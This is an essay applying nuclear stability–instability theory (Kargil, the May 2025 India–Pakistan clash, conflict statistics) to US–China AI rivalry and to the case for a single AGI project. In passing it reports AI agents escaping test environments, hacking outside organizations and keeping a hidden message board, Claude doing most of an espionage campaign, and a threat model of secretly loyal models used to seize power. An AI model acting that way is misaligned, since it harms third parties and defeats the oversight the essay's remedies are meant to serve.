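Unlike California and OpenAI, the United States and China have no court to settle a dispute over a copied or sabotaged AI model, so each has to decide how hard to retaliate. Fear of a major war should keep both from escalating too far, but it may also make smaller attacks more common, because each side expects the other to hold back. Strategists call this the stability–instability paradox.

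### Why a stable deterrent might encourage small wars

The British strategist Basil Liddell Hart wrote in 1954 that the hydrogen bomb made full-scale war less likely and limited war more likely. The American political scientist Glenn Snyder set out the logic in a 1965 essay, and Robert Jervis gave it its best-known form in 1984. "Stability" here means that nuclear war is unlikely, and "instability" that conventional war is likely. The argument runs roughly as follows:

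1. Two rivals each have a second-strike force, so neither will start an all-out nuclear war.
2. Each knows this about the other.
3. A threat to answer a small attack with nuclear weapons is therefore hard to believe.
4. A state that expects to win a small war has less reason to fear starting one.
5. So small wars become more likely.

Snyder and Jervis were both less sure of the paradox than many who cite them. Arms Control Wonk's *The Stability-Instability Paradox* (2010) quotes Snyder as adding that "one could argue precisely the opposite." Jervis came to doubt that nuclear stability made conventional war more likely, because an attacker could never be sure of keeping a small war under control. Waltz relies on the same uncertainty when he argues that even a slight chance of retaliation deters.

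The paradox worried American planners because NATO looked weaker on the ground. In 1955 it had fewer than 25 effective divisions, while the Soviet Union had about 30 in Eastern Europe and at least 60 more in its western regions, though later analysts questioned how large the Soviet advantage was. The United States responded by making it more likely that a Soviet invasion would lead to nuclear war. It stationed troops in Europe as a trip wire and put nuclear weapons where an invading army would run into them. Trager (2024) points out in *Nuclear Stability and Conventional Conflict* that strategists avoided the word "destabilize" and spoke of "coupling" a conventional war to a nuclear one. The Soviet Union never invaded, but it may never have intended to.

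In *India and Pakistan's Unstable Peace*, Paul Kapur (2005) argues that this logic fits Cold War Europe but that the opposite holds in South Asia. In Europe, NATO expected the Soviet Union to seize territory, and the Soviet Union also had the stronger conventional forces. In South Asia, Pakistan wants to change the border in Kashmir, but India is stronger. Kapur gives India about 1.17 million active troops to Pakistan's 550,000, and twice as many combat aircraft. If nuclear escalation were out of the question, India could answer a small attack with an invasion and win. A very stable nuclear balance should therefore make Pakistan cautious.

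Kapur argues that Pakistan is bold because the balance is somewhat *unstable*. A small Pakistani attack is unlikely to start a nuclear war at once, but a full-scale Indian response might, so India hesitates to respond that way. The danger also draws in foreign governments, which may press for a settlement that is better for Pakistan than it could win alone.

In a hypothetical example, either country would lose 1,000 points in a nuclear war, and India would gain 10 from winning a full-scale war. India will hold back if it thinks a full-scale war has more than a 1 percent chance of turning nuclear. Pakistan would gain 5 from a successful small attack, so it will try one only if it thinks the chance of nuclear war is below 0.5 percent. Pakistan therefore does best when a full-scale war would be very dangerous and a small one fairly safe. A stronger attacker, such as the Soviet Union, would want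 both to be safe.

If Snyder's logic holds, a safer nuclear balance may lead to more small wars, but if Kapur is right, making nuclear escalation less likely could discourage Pakistan from starting them.

### Kargil, 1999

In February 1999 the Indian and Pakistani prime ministers, Atal Behari Vajpayee and Nawaz Sharif, signed a declaration in Lahore promising to work to prevent nuclear and conventional conflict. According to Sagan, the Pakistani army had planned an operation in Kashmir a few months earlier. Soldiers of its Northern Light Infantry, supported by civilian insurgents, crossed the Line of Control that divides the territory and occupied a strip 8 to 12 kilometers deep along a 150-kilometer front near the town of Kargil.

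India discovered the Pakistani soldiers in May. For almost two months Indian troops attacked their mountain positions and Indian aircraft bombed them, but the cabinet forbade both to cross the Line of Control. Vajpayee told Washington that he might have to order attacks into Pakistan, and American satellite images showed India preparing tanks and heavy artillery farther south. In July Sharif flew to Washington and agreed to withdraw. More than 1,000 soldiers had died, enough for the conflict to count as a war under the usual definition. The retreat was a major cause of the coup that overthrew Sharif in October.

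Waltz considered Kargil compatible with his theory. He accepted that nuclear weapons "tempt countries to fight small wars," as Kapur quotes him, and thought they were possible because large wars were not. On this reading, deterrence served its main purpose at Kargil, since the fighting stayed in the mountains and India never invaded. This is a reasonable defense of his claim about major war, but it requires abandoning the stronger claim that nuclear states do not fight each other.

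Sagan agrees that the Pakistani army believed a stable nuclear balance would let it attack safely, but he thinks it was mainly officers who believed this. During the fighting, army leaders said there was "no chance" of a full-scale war, while Sharif said he was trying to avoid nuclear war and feared that India was about to attack. The planners had focused on surprise and given little thought to how India or the rest of the world would react. Sharif apparently approved the operation, but it is unclear whether anyone had fully explained its scale or possible consequences to him.

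Sagan's evidence does not settle the disagreement between Snyder and Kapur. The army may have been confident because it thought nuclear war was impossible, as in Snyder's logic, or because it expected fear of nuclear war to restrain India, as Kapur argues. Pakistan's foreign secretary warned in May that his country would use "any weapon in our arsenal" to defend its territory. That threat would have been pointless if Pakistan had wanted India to feel safe from escalation.

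Historians also disagree about what restrained India at Kargil. The army chief at the time, V. P. Malik, said political leaders wanted international support. Šumit Ganguly, a scholar of South Asia, doubts that world opinion could have restrained an angry country before an election, and credits Pakistan's nuclear weapons. He infers this motive without a clear public statement from Indian leaders, so his case is plausible but hard to confirm. Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Conditional restraint* argues that Kargil is not a case of nuclear deterrence, and War on the Rocks' *Nuclear Weapons Did Not Embolden Pakistan* rejects the related claim that nuclear weapons emboldened Pakistan.

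### Four days in May 2025

On April 22, 2025, gunmen killed 26 civilians at Pahalgam, in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed militants based in Pakistan. Early on May 7, it attacked nine sites in Pakistan and Pakistani-administered Kashmir. India called the sites terrorist camps, which Pakistan disputed. The two countries then exchanged missiles, drones and artillery fire. *Ceasefire Halts India, Pakistan Missile Exchange* (Kimball and Liang, 2025) describes the exchange as their worst direct military violence since Kargil.

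Pakistan's military said 40 civilians and 11 of its own personnel were killed. Indian officials reported about 20 civilians and at least five soldiers killed, and claimed that Indian attacks had killed more than 100 militants. President Trump announced a ceasefire on May 10. Chatham House's *India–Pakistan ceasefire remains shaky, with relations unlikely to return to status quo* (2025) notes that both governments confirmed it but gave different accounts of how it came about. The ceasefire broke down within hours, but an uneasy truce then held.

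Park's *Nuclear Opportunism* takes the conflicts of 2025 as evidence for the paradox. India's part in the May fighting resembles Snyder's logic, with the stronger state using force because it expects the conflict to stay below the nuclear level. It fits Kapur's original account less well. In 2005 he wrote that India had refused to answer Pakistani attacks with strikes across the border, but in 2025 India made such strikes on the first night. Kapur could reply that fear of escalation still kept India from sending its army across. If Pakistan supported the gunmen, which it denies, their attack would fit his account of a weaker state provoking a stronger one.

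Nautilus Institute's *Escalation Dynamics Under the Nuclear Shadow* credits deterrence with helping to prevent a full-scale war since 1998. But the level of force that India considers safe has risen, and nobody can be sure where Pakistan's limit lies. On May 10 Pakistan's army said India had fired missiles at three air bases, including Nur Khan, which is close to the headquarters that manages Pakistan's nuclear arsenal. Sagan warned in 2001 that Indian plans to bomb Pakistani air bases with conventional weapons could make Pakistan fear losing its nuclear forces, and so tempt it to use them first.

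That day the military also said the prime minister had called a meeting of the body that controls Pakistan's nuclear weapons. The defense minister then denied that any meeting was scheduled. The contradiction may have been a deliberate signal or simple confusion, and Indian officials would have had to guess which.

After Kargil, Sagan worried that each country had learned that the other would back down if threatened. India believed its threats had forced Pakistan to retreat, while Pakistan's new military rulers blamed Sharif's lack of nerve. *One Year After Pahalgam* (Pervaiz, 2026) describes how the two countries also came away from May 2025 with competing accounts. If both think that toughness worked, both may start the next crisis at a higher level of escalation.

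### What the statistics can settle

Political scientists have looked beyond famous cases by comparing thousands of pairs of states. As the paradox predicts, *Evaluating the Nuclear Peace Hypothesis* (Rauchhaus, 2009) found that the odds of war fell sharply when both states had nuclear weapons, but that such pairs took more risks in lesser disputes. *Questioning the Effect of Nuclear Weapons on Conflict* (Bell and Miller, 2015) found no significant difference in either wars or lesser disputes.

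Their disagreement about war comes largely from a problem of method. Rauchhaus's data contain no wars between nuclear states. Statisticians call this "separation," which occurs when one variable perfectly predicts another in the observed cases. The fit of a standard model then keeps improving as the estimated effect grows, without limit. This probably explains why, according to Bell and Miller, earlier work implied that pairs of nuclear states were about 2.7 million times less likely to fight wars.

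Researchers have to add an assumption to get a sensible estimate. *Dealing with Separation in Logistic Regression Models* (Rainey 2016) used Bell and Miller's data and warned that the usual assumption often has too much influence on the answer. *Separation and Rare Events* (Beiser-McGrath 2020) showed that it can reverse the result. In the simplest case, the usual correction amounts to adding half an observation to each of the four combinations of nuclear status and war. The table shows the effect on Rauchhaus's data, and its last row shows what would happen if the data included a single war between nuclear states.

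| | Both states nuclear | All other pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Observations | 805 | 454,814 |
| Wars | 0 | 62 |
| Rate of war | 0 | 0.014% |
| Rate after the usual correction | 0.062% | 0.014% |
| Rate with one war between nuclear states | 0.124% | 0.014% |

The correction makes nuclear pairs look about 4.5 times as likely to go to war as other pairs, although they fought no wars in the data. Counting one conflict such as Kargil as a war would raise that figure to nine. At the rate for other pairs, we would expect only 0.11 wars in the 805 observations of nuclear pairs. Even if nuclear weapons made war five times as likely, there would be a 58 percent chance of seeing no wars in those observations.

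This calculation is somewhat unfair to Waltz, because most other pairs of countries have little reason to fight. The United States and the Soviet Union were far more likely to go to war than two distant countries with no quarrel, so their long peace is stronger evidence for his argument than the average rate suggests.

The same difficulty affects the results on lesser disputes. Bailo and Goldsmith (2021), in *No paradox here*, note that Rauchhaus's comparison treats France and Britain as a nuclear pair like any other, and gives a pair such as Botswana and Costa Rica as much weight as India and Pakistan. In their data, 25 of 44 nuclear pairs had no conflict at all. India and Pakistan averaged 3.54 on a scale of conflict, compared with 0.25 for the average nuclear pair and 0.01 for the average non-nuclear pair. Rivals are more likely than other states to seek nuclear weapons, so a nuclear pair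 may fight more for reasons unrelated to the weapons. Bell and Miller controlled for earlier conflict, which helps explain why their answer differs from Rauchhaus's.

Bailo and Goldsmith estimated how much India and Pakistan, China and India, and North Korea and the United States would have fought without nuclear weapons. For each pair, they built a stand-in from a weighted mix of other pairs of countries, then compared the two after the weapons appeared. Only one of the three pairs behaved as the paradox predicts. Their method suits the question better than pooling every pair in the world, but three cases can't support a general rule in either direction.

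The paradox may also appear in indirect conflict, which the earlier studies overlooked. Atwell and Logan (2026) found in *Shadow Wars in the Shadow of the Bomb* that pairs of nuclear states were significantly more likely to engage in this kind of conflict. AI rivals have many ways to hurt an opponent without sending soldiers, so this result may matter more for AI than the dispute over wars.

Bell and Miller also found that pairs with only one nuclear state had more low-level conflict. They attribute this to states wanting more once they have nuclear weapons, rather than to weaker states using the weapons as a shield. A country that took a large lead in AI might likewise get into more disputes because its ambitions had grown, even if AI gave it no protection from retaliation.

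### Distillation, espionage and sabotage

On September 8, 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation, which means training their own models on the outputs of American ones (The Next Web, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, September 2026). Chinese officials had already defended the practice as a standard technique in talks that July, according to Reuters's *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (November 2026).

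Both governments have a point. Distillation is common and not illegal in itself, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict its use for building competing models. People also disagree about how much distillation matters. An unnamed American official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

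Espionage is more plainly hostile. In *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), Anthropic reported that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude to try to break into about thirty organizations, and had succeeded in a few cases. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the work, with people stepping in at only a few decision points in each operation.

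Distillation and espionage are weak evidence that the paradox applies to AI. They do look like low-level conflict beneath a stable nuclear balance. The United States and China can each destroy the other's cities, neither wants a war, and Washington answered the alleged distillation with a public accusation. But under the paradox, stability *causes* the lesser conflict, so it is useful to ask, as Bailo and Goldsmith do, what would have happened otherwise. Chinese companies would have the same commercial reason to distill American models if neither country had nuclear weapons. States also spied on each other long before 1945, and allies still do.

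AI also lacks a stable top level of its own. With nuclear weapons, both sides avoid launching a nuclear attack. The AI equivalent of that attack would be a bid for dominance, but no established threat deters one. MAIM is still a proposal, and American and Chinese developers keep working on stronger models. The two countries are better described as competing openly in AI under a nuclear balance that makes war unattractive. That balance limits how violently they compete, but it does not stop either from trying to win.

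The levels are also less separate than in the nuclear case. Pakistan could take a ridge in Kashmir without changing how many warheads India had, but a developer that copies a rival's model directly reduces the rival's lead. If a Chinese company trailed by seven months and obtained a complete copy of the best American model, the gap in available models would close almost immediately. American officials who think a lead in AI will decide the future could then treat the theft as a strategic defeat, even though it began as ordinary espionage.

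Sabotage would be a closer match to the paradox, because it requires some confidence that the victim will not respond with war. Hendrycks and his colleagues rely on that confidence, since nobody would believe a threat to sabotage a data center if doing so were likely to start a nuclear war. But the safer sabotage seems, the more often states may use it, including against projects that pose no danger. MAIM therefore requires small attacks to be safe enough to threaten credibly but risky enough that states do not use them routinely.

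Kapur's explanation suggests a different danger, that a nuclear power losing the AI race could sabotage the leader's data centers and count on fear of nuclear war to limit the response. Such a power resembles Pakistan in his account, since it dislikes where things are heading and would do badly in an open contest. Horowitz favors making nuclear arsenals more secure because it would reduce the temptation to automate them, but this would not remove the option of sabotage.

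Data centers abroad raise the same problem that NATO faced in Europe. The United States might credibly threaten a severe response to an attack on its own territory, but a threat to risk nuclear war over a data center in the Gulf that runs an American company's models is less believable. To make that threat more credible, it could station troops nearby as a trip wire or promise in advance to treat such an attack as one on itself. Either step would discourage an attack but make one more dangerous if it happened. American planners accepted the same tradeoff when they tied Europe's defense to nuclear weapons.

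### How a small operation becomes a large one

Even if the paradox is true, small conflicts might be worth accepting to avoid large ones. Waltz seems to have thought so. Whether they are depends on how often small conflicts escalate. With ten operations a year, each with a 1 percent chance of growing into a serious war, the yearly risk is about 10 percent. If better deterrence halves the chance for each operation, but governments feel safe enough to carry out thirty, the risk rises to about 14 percent.

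Organizations affect both numbers because they can start operations their leaders did not intend and misjudge a rival's. In India's Brasstacks exercise, for example, the army assembled about 250,000 troops and 1,500 tanks near Pakistan in late 1986 and issued them live ammunition. Pakistan put its forces on alert, and the crisis ended only after the two prime ministers spoke by telephone and Pakistan sent envoys to India.

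Many scholars regard Brasstacks as an ordinary exercise that Pakistan misread. Sagan argues that the Indian army chief, General Krishnaswami Sundarji, hoped to provoke Pakistan into giving him an excuse to destroy its nuclear program. A senior commander, P. N. Hoon, later wrote in a memoir that the exercise was a plan for war and that Prime Minister Rajiv Gandhi had not known. Memoirs can be distorted by old grudges, but Sagan also points out that the army did not fully notify Pakistan beforehand, and did not use a special hotline to explain itself when Pakistan asked. If Sagan is right, there was no single Indian intention for Pakistani officers to work out, because the general and the prime minister intended different things.

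A cyber unit could exceed its orders less visibly than an army. Its leaders might authorize it to copy files from a foreign AI laboratory, and its staff might also install software that could disable the laboratory's computers, in case they were ever told to do so. Even if the staff only copied files, a security team that discovered the intrusion would have to consider possible sabotage, because access that lets an intruder read a training run's files may also let the intruder change them.

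An attack can also damage things the attacker did not mean to hit. The American military has used Claude in its operations, so an attack meant to slow a commercial AI company could interrupt a service that officers depend on. If that happened during a crisis over Taiwan, they might take it for the start of a war. As in Sagan's warning about air bases, the attacker may regard a target as conventional while the victim relies on it for something much more important.

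Secrecy makes such mistakes harder to correct. At Kargil, Pakistan insisted that the fighters were local insurgents. But some carried Pakistani military identity cards, and a call India intercepted between the army chief, Pervez Musharraf, and one of his senior officers revealed the army's role. A government that has been deceived this way has good reason to disbelieve the next denial, even a true one. If the missile that India accidentally fired into Pakistan in 2022 had been fired in May 2025 instead, Pakistan would have had little reason to believe India's explanation that it was an accident.

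With AI, a government could also issue a false denial sincerely. OpenAI did not know at first that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. If the victim had been a Chinese laboratory, Beijing might have called Washington on a hotline, Washington might have asked OpenAI, and Beijing could have received a false denial that everyone on the American side believed.

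## A single AI project and regulated rivalry compared

A single AI project would also be an organization, with budgets, secrets, internal politics and people who have careers to protect. The strongest reply to the organizational critique of AI rivalry is therefore that merging every developer into one would not remove the failures Sagan found. It might make them harder to correct, since few people outside the project would understand its systems well enough to criticize them.

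The American nuclear record partly supports this reply. The Strategic Air Command had no American competitor in long-range bombers or land-based missiles, yet its officers rigged the missiles at Malmstrom and someone then altered the evidence. But it had a Soviet rival, and fear of a surprise attack led to its riskiest alerts, so its record cannot show how an organization with no rival would behave. Civilian analysts and officials, rather than competitors, corrected the command. Similar outsiders could correct a single AI project if they could see its work and had the authority to change it.

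Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, asks what a project under direct US government control would need, without taking a position on whether to create one. Much of her list deals with problems like those Sagan describes. Technical staff would learn of a danger first, so they would have to report to the project's leaders at regular intervals, whenever they increased computing power by a set amount, and whenever a model showed one of a list of dangerous abilities. Staff could object anonymously through a representative, and either staff or leaders could order an emergency pause. A board of technical experts, with legal authority from Congress, could stop the project from training a new model.

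Hastings-Woodhouse suggests copying CRITIC for emergencies. US agencies use this system to send urgent warnings to the president, and in its first year it cut the time critical intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. A similar channel would help only if someone judged the news important enough to send.

Secrecy would be a bigger problem for a government project than for a company. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, cites a New York Times report that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Employees of a classified project could go to prison for telling a newspaper something similar.

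### The case for one Western project and against it

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) examines how merging Western developers would affect racing, the theft of models and the concentration of power.

A single project would end the race between Western companies, which could matter a great deal according to the models of competition. A single decision-maker may also use shared resources better, as the coordinator did in *Worse Together*. But Forethought expects some racing to continue between teams inside the project, and thinks regulation could slow separate companies too. Merging the companies would also remove their reasons to scrutinize each other's systems and to compete on safety.

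The effect of a single project on the race with China is less clear. Pooling Western computing power might lengthen the American lead and leave more time to pause before the most dangerous stage. But China might respond by merging its own developers or blockading Taiwan. A government that had justified the project as a way to beat China would also find it politically difficult to pause, even with a long lead.

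A merged project would have fewer security systems to defend and more government help in defending them. But it would also be a more valuable target and might provoke more serious attacks before its defenses were ready. If states adopted MAIM, it would be the obvious project to sabotage.

Forethought worries most about concentrated power. With a few steps filled in, the danger is roughly this:

1. The project has the most capable AI in the West, and no competitor gives it a reason to sell its best models, so it can keep them for itself.
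2. Someone with access to the training gives those models a secret loyalty, a hidden disposition to serve one person or group.
3. Few people outside the project have the skill to discover this.
4. The government comes to rely on the models for its own security.
5. The group uses them to seize power, and nobody who would resist has AI of comparable strength.

Designers could weaken some of these steps. For example, the project could let many companies adapt its models and compete to sell them, which would give the public better access. Forethought replies that this arrangement would be a matter of policy, which a project with enough power could drop, whereas a company with competitors has to sell good products to survive.

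Forethought tentatively concludes that one Western project would probably be worse than several, but warns against confidence in either direction. Its argument about power is persuasive, but it assumes that governments can control the worst effects of racing, and so far American rules on AI have been mostly voluntary. A fair comparison should assume equally capable government in both cases, because a government too weak to slow several companies may also be too weak to control a single project that its own security depends on.

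An international project might answer part of the objection, because member governments could watch for any one of them trying to seize control. They would also have less reason to sabotage a project they partly owned. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) tentatively favors the idea and drafts a treaty in plain English. But the members would have to agree on who could halt the work, and a member that quit would take its scientists' knowledge with it. If the project included everyone, it would also have no rival to keep it alert, so Craig's worry about complacency would apply.

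### How many accidents rivals would have to contain

A simple calculation shows how well rivals must check each other to be as safe as one project. Suppose a single project has a small probability p of a serious accident over some period, and nobody contains it. Now suppose there are n developers instead. Each has probability kp, so k is its risk relative to the single project's, and the others contain a share c of the accidents before they become disasters. The chance of at least one disaster is then about n × k × p × (1 − c), which is no greater than p if

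c ≥ 1 − 1/(nk).

If five developers are each as careful as the single project would be, rivals must contain at least 80 percent of accidents to match its safety. For example, if each developer has a 2 percent chance of a serious accident, the five together have about a 10 percent chance, and containing 80 percent of accidents brings that back to 2 percent. The required share rises to 90 percent if competition doubles each developer's risk and falls to 60 percent if outside scrutiny halves it.

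| Developers | Scrutiny halves each one's risk | Same risk as the single project | Competition doubles each one's risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 50% | 75% |
| 3 | 33% | 67% | 83% |
| 5 | 60% | 80% | 90% |
| 10 | 80% | 90% | 95% |

These figures would be hard to meet, since no rival developer is known to have contained any of the AI accidents of 2026 described earlier. Hugging Face, a victim, contained one, but victims can also defend themselves against a single project. If victims contained half of the single project's accidents, five rivals and the victims together would have to contain 90 percent of the rivals' accidents to match it. If rivals contained nothing, five developers would match the single project only if each had at most a fifth of its risk. That is possible if the lack of competition made the single project very complacent.

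The calculation assumes that risk depends on the number of organizations, but it may depend more on how much dangerous work they do. A merged project that ran as many risky tests as five companies might have as many accidents as all five. In that case, the five companies would be as safe as the merged project even if rivals contained none of the accidents. The case for merging therefore depends on the project doing less of this work, or doing it more carefully.

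Shared flaws have little effect on the comparison. Suppose a fifth of accidents come from a flaw in every developer's systems, which makes them all fail at once and leaves nobody to contain the accident. The single project would have the same flaw and so the same risk from it, and five rivals would still have to contain 80 percent of the other accidents to match the single project's safety. The assumption that p is small also makes little difference. If p is 30 percent, five independent developers still have to contain about 77 percent of accidents.

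A more serious omission is the seizure of power. Let q be the extra chance that someone seizes power through a single project, and count this as equally bad as a serious accident. For developers with the same accident risk as the single project, the condition becomes

c ≥ 1 − (1 + q/p)/n.

Five rivals have to contain only 60 percent of accidents if q equals p, and none if q is four times p. Someone who shares Forethought's fear can therefore prefer several developers even if they are poor at containing each other's accidents. The risk of war or sabotage between rivals would be a reason to prefer a single project.

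A single Western project would still leave other projects elsewhere in the world. If three American developers merged and China kept one project, the number of developers would fall from four to two. Assuming each developer poses the same risk, the original four would have to contain 50 percent of their accidents to have as few uncontained accidents as two developers that contained none. Matching a single developer that contained none would require them to contain 75 percent.

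### Sagan's remedies and their AI counterparts

In his debate with Waltz, Sagan argued that the United States and Russia should become more like some of the newer nuclear states. He wanted very small arsenals, with weapon components stored apart from the missiles and aircraft that would carry them, and civilian organizations in control of the warheads. He also favored sharing safety technology that does not make weapons quicker to use.

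Sagan had modest expectations for this advice. Powerful militaries are unlikely to give up their influence, so he thought efforts to strengthen civilian control would work best "precisely where they are least needed." Safety assistance could also backfire if it convinced a new nuclear state that it could safely keep a large arsenal on high alert.

AI developers could adopt versions of most of these remedies. The equivalent of a small arsenal would be running fewer dangerous experiments at once and keeping fewer copies of the most capable internal models. Separating components would mean keeping apart dangerous abilities, relaxed safeguards and routes to the internet, all of which OpenAI's hacking test combined. Taking forces off high alert resembles OpenAI's new rule that staff pause a test unless they can quickly explain an alarm. Governments could similarly refuse to let AI systems retaliate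 automatically.

Storing warheads apart from missiles can make a country less safe from a surprise attack, but the AI measures mostly take time and money. A developer may still resist them if its competitors do not adopt them. A single project would have no domestic competitors, and a law that bound every company could also remove this problem among them. The hazard Sagan saw in safety assistance would remain in both cases.

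Sharing safety knowledge would address an organization's tendency to learn only from its own accidents. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that Anthropic has disclosed four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and accessed other organizations' systems without authorization. Meta and OpenAI have disclosed similar escapes from tests. A company that promptly reported its first escape to the others could have given them a chance to close the same route. For this to work, companies would need to protect people who report mistakes and explain how each failure happened.

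### The White House accord and outside inspection

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and six companies signed on September 29, 2026, is the broadest American attempt to make the rivals safer. The accord uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) note in *AISN #83*. Its outside audits and board committees address two failures that Sagan found in the military. The auditor makes it harder for a unit to grade its own work. The board committee receives reports from the auditor and the internal teams, so bad news can reach it without going through managers who would prefer to keep it quiet. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set common standards.

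The accord is weaker on enforcement. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that Trump called it "morally binding" and that companies were already taking some of the steps. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, questioned putting so much faith in self-policing. Anthropic's Dario Amodei signed the accord but called it only "a start," according to Basu.

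The government has since added some pressure. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) describes a task force under the director of national intelligence that also includes the vice president and the treasury secretary. On December 3, its chairs and the companies set deadlines for four of the accord's goals, according to *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (Political Wire, 2026). The companies are to hire their auditors by December 31, and the deadlines for control standards and board reviews fall in January (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

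Deadlines make it easier to see whether a company has done what it promised, but an auditor hired on time can still be lenient. The company chooses and pays the auditor, who may want to be hired again. Even METR's unpaid researchers considered how their report might affect future invitations. If all six companies hired auditors from the same few firms, those auditors could overlook the same faults at every company.

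Government inspectors would depend less on the companies' goodwill. In May 2026 the Commerce Department signed agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) describes a June executive order under which a group led by the National Security Agency was to write rules for government access to models for up to thirty days before release. Testing before release could catch a dangerous product, but inspectors, like rivals, would also need access to internal models.

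The White House does not plan to publish its framework for these tests, as Forlini (2026) reports in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*. Secrecy may be justified because companies could train their models to pass a published test. But outsiders cannot judge the quality of a secret test, and an agency that never has to defend its methods may keep using bad ones.

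Inspection favors rivalry over a single project only if rivalry makes inspection better. If inspectors catch half of all dangerous faults in either arrangement, both become half as risky, and five rivals must still contain 80 percent of the remaining accidents to be as safe as a single project. Rivalry might improve inspection, because inspectors could compare companies with one another and hire experts who did not owe their careers to the project they were inspecting.

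### Hotlines and verification between rivals

The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that they also planned a dialogue on AI in November and a memorandum on crisis communication between their militaries. Such a channel could stop a government from mistaking a rival's accident for an attack, but only if officials know what happened. It would work much better if companies had to report escaped agents to their governments within hours.

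Officials must also agree on when to use it. The announcements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) refer to "incidents" without defining the term, and one side might see an agent probing a ministry's website as an incident while the other sees ordinary internet traffic. Trump showed little interest in going further. Rugaber and colleagues report that, when asked about cooperation, he said he had not wanted to do anything because the United States was leading.

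Treaties that limit AI would require stronger evidence of compliance than a phone call. In *Part III* of a study of "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees," Aarne and Petrie (2025) propose adding a secure processor to advanced AI chips. The processor could prove to outsiders what a chip had been used for and enforce agreed limits on its future use. Its designers would have to convince governments that it had no backdoor, a hidden way for someone to control it.

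One solution is for two rival blocs to each make a processor to the same specification. Every operation would run on both, and the device would lock if their outputs differed. This use of redundancy is promising because the blocs' distrust would give each a strong reason to find the other's tricks. AI models from different American companies lack that independence. However, a mistake in the shared specification would affect both processors.

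Inspectors would also have to watch the factories. Among other checks, Aarne and Petrie suggest examining about one finished device in 1,000 in great detail. If a cheater slipped in 1,000 altered devices, the chance of examining at least one would be

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰,

or about 63 percent. That is useful against a state that needs many chips for a secret training run. But a single altered device may be enough to steal a powerful model, and this check would have only a 0.1 percent chance of finding it. Other safeguards would have to stop the theft. Governments would also have to register older chips that lacked the processor.

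Verification could make a preventive attack on the wrong target much less likely. In the earlier example of 1,000 foreign projects, 27 percent of alarms were correct. If better evidence cut the rate of false alarms from 5 percent to half a percent, about 79 percent of alarms would be correct. But Aarne and Petrie assume that states would deter cheating by threatening some form of retaliation, so officials would still have to decide how to respond to an alarm that might be false.

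The table sets each measure against the organizational failure it is best suited to address.

| Measure | Failure it addresses | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer risky tests, separated components and default pauses | Small faults combine before anyone can react | Managers grant exceptions under pressure |
| Incident reporting | Developers learn only from their own accidents | Staff do not recognize an event as an incident |
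| Outside inspection | Units judge their own work | Inspectors depend on the developer or test for the wrong danger |
| White House accord | Bad news does not reach the board | A board that knows the risk chooses to go ahead |
| Crisis hotline | A rival mistakes an accident for an attack | Officials do not know what a company's agents did |
| Hardware verification | States hide projects or misjudge a rival's | Developers do careless work within the agreed limits |
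| Joint project | Members race or sabotage each other | The project becomes complacent or a faction takes it over |

None of these measures would reliably help when people see a warning but do not understand it. OpenAI's staff had found the agents' message board in June, and a rule requiring them to report serious incidents would have changed nothing if they did not consider it serious. An inspector might have made the same judgment, especially one who had approved the test. Default pauses come closest to solving this, because staff can stop a test before they understand what is wrong, but only if something has raised an alarm.
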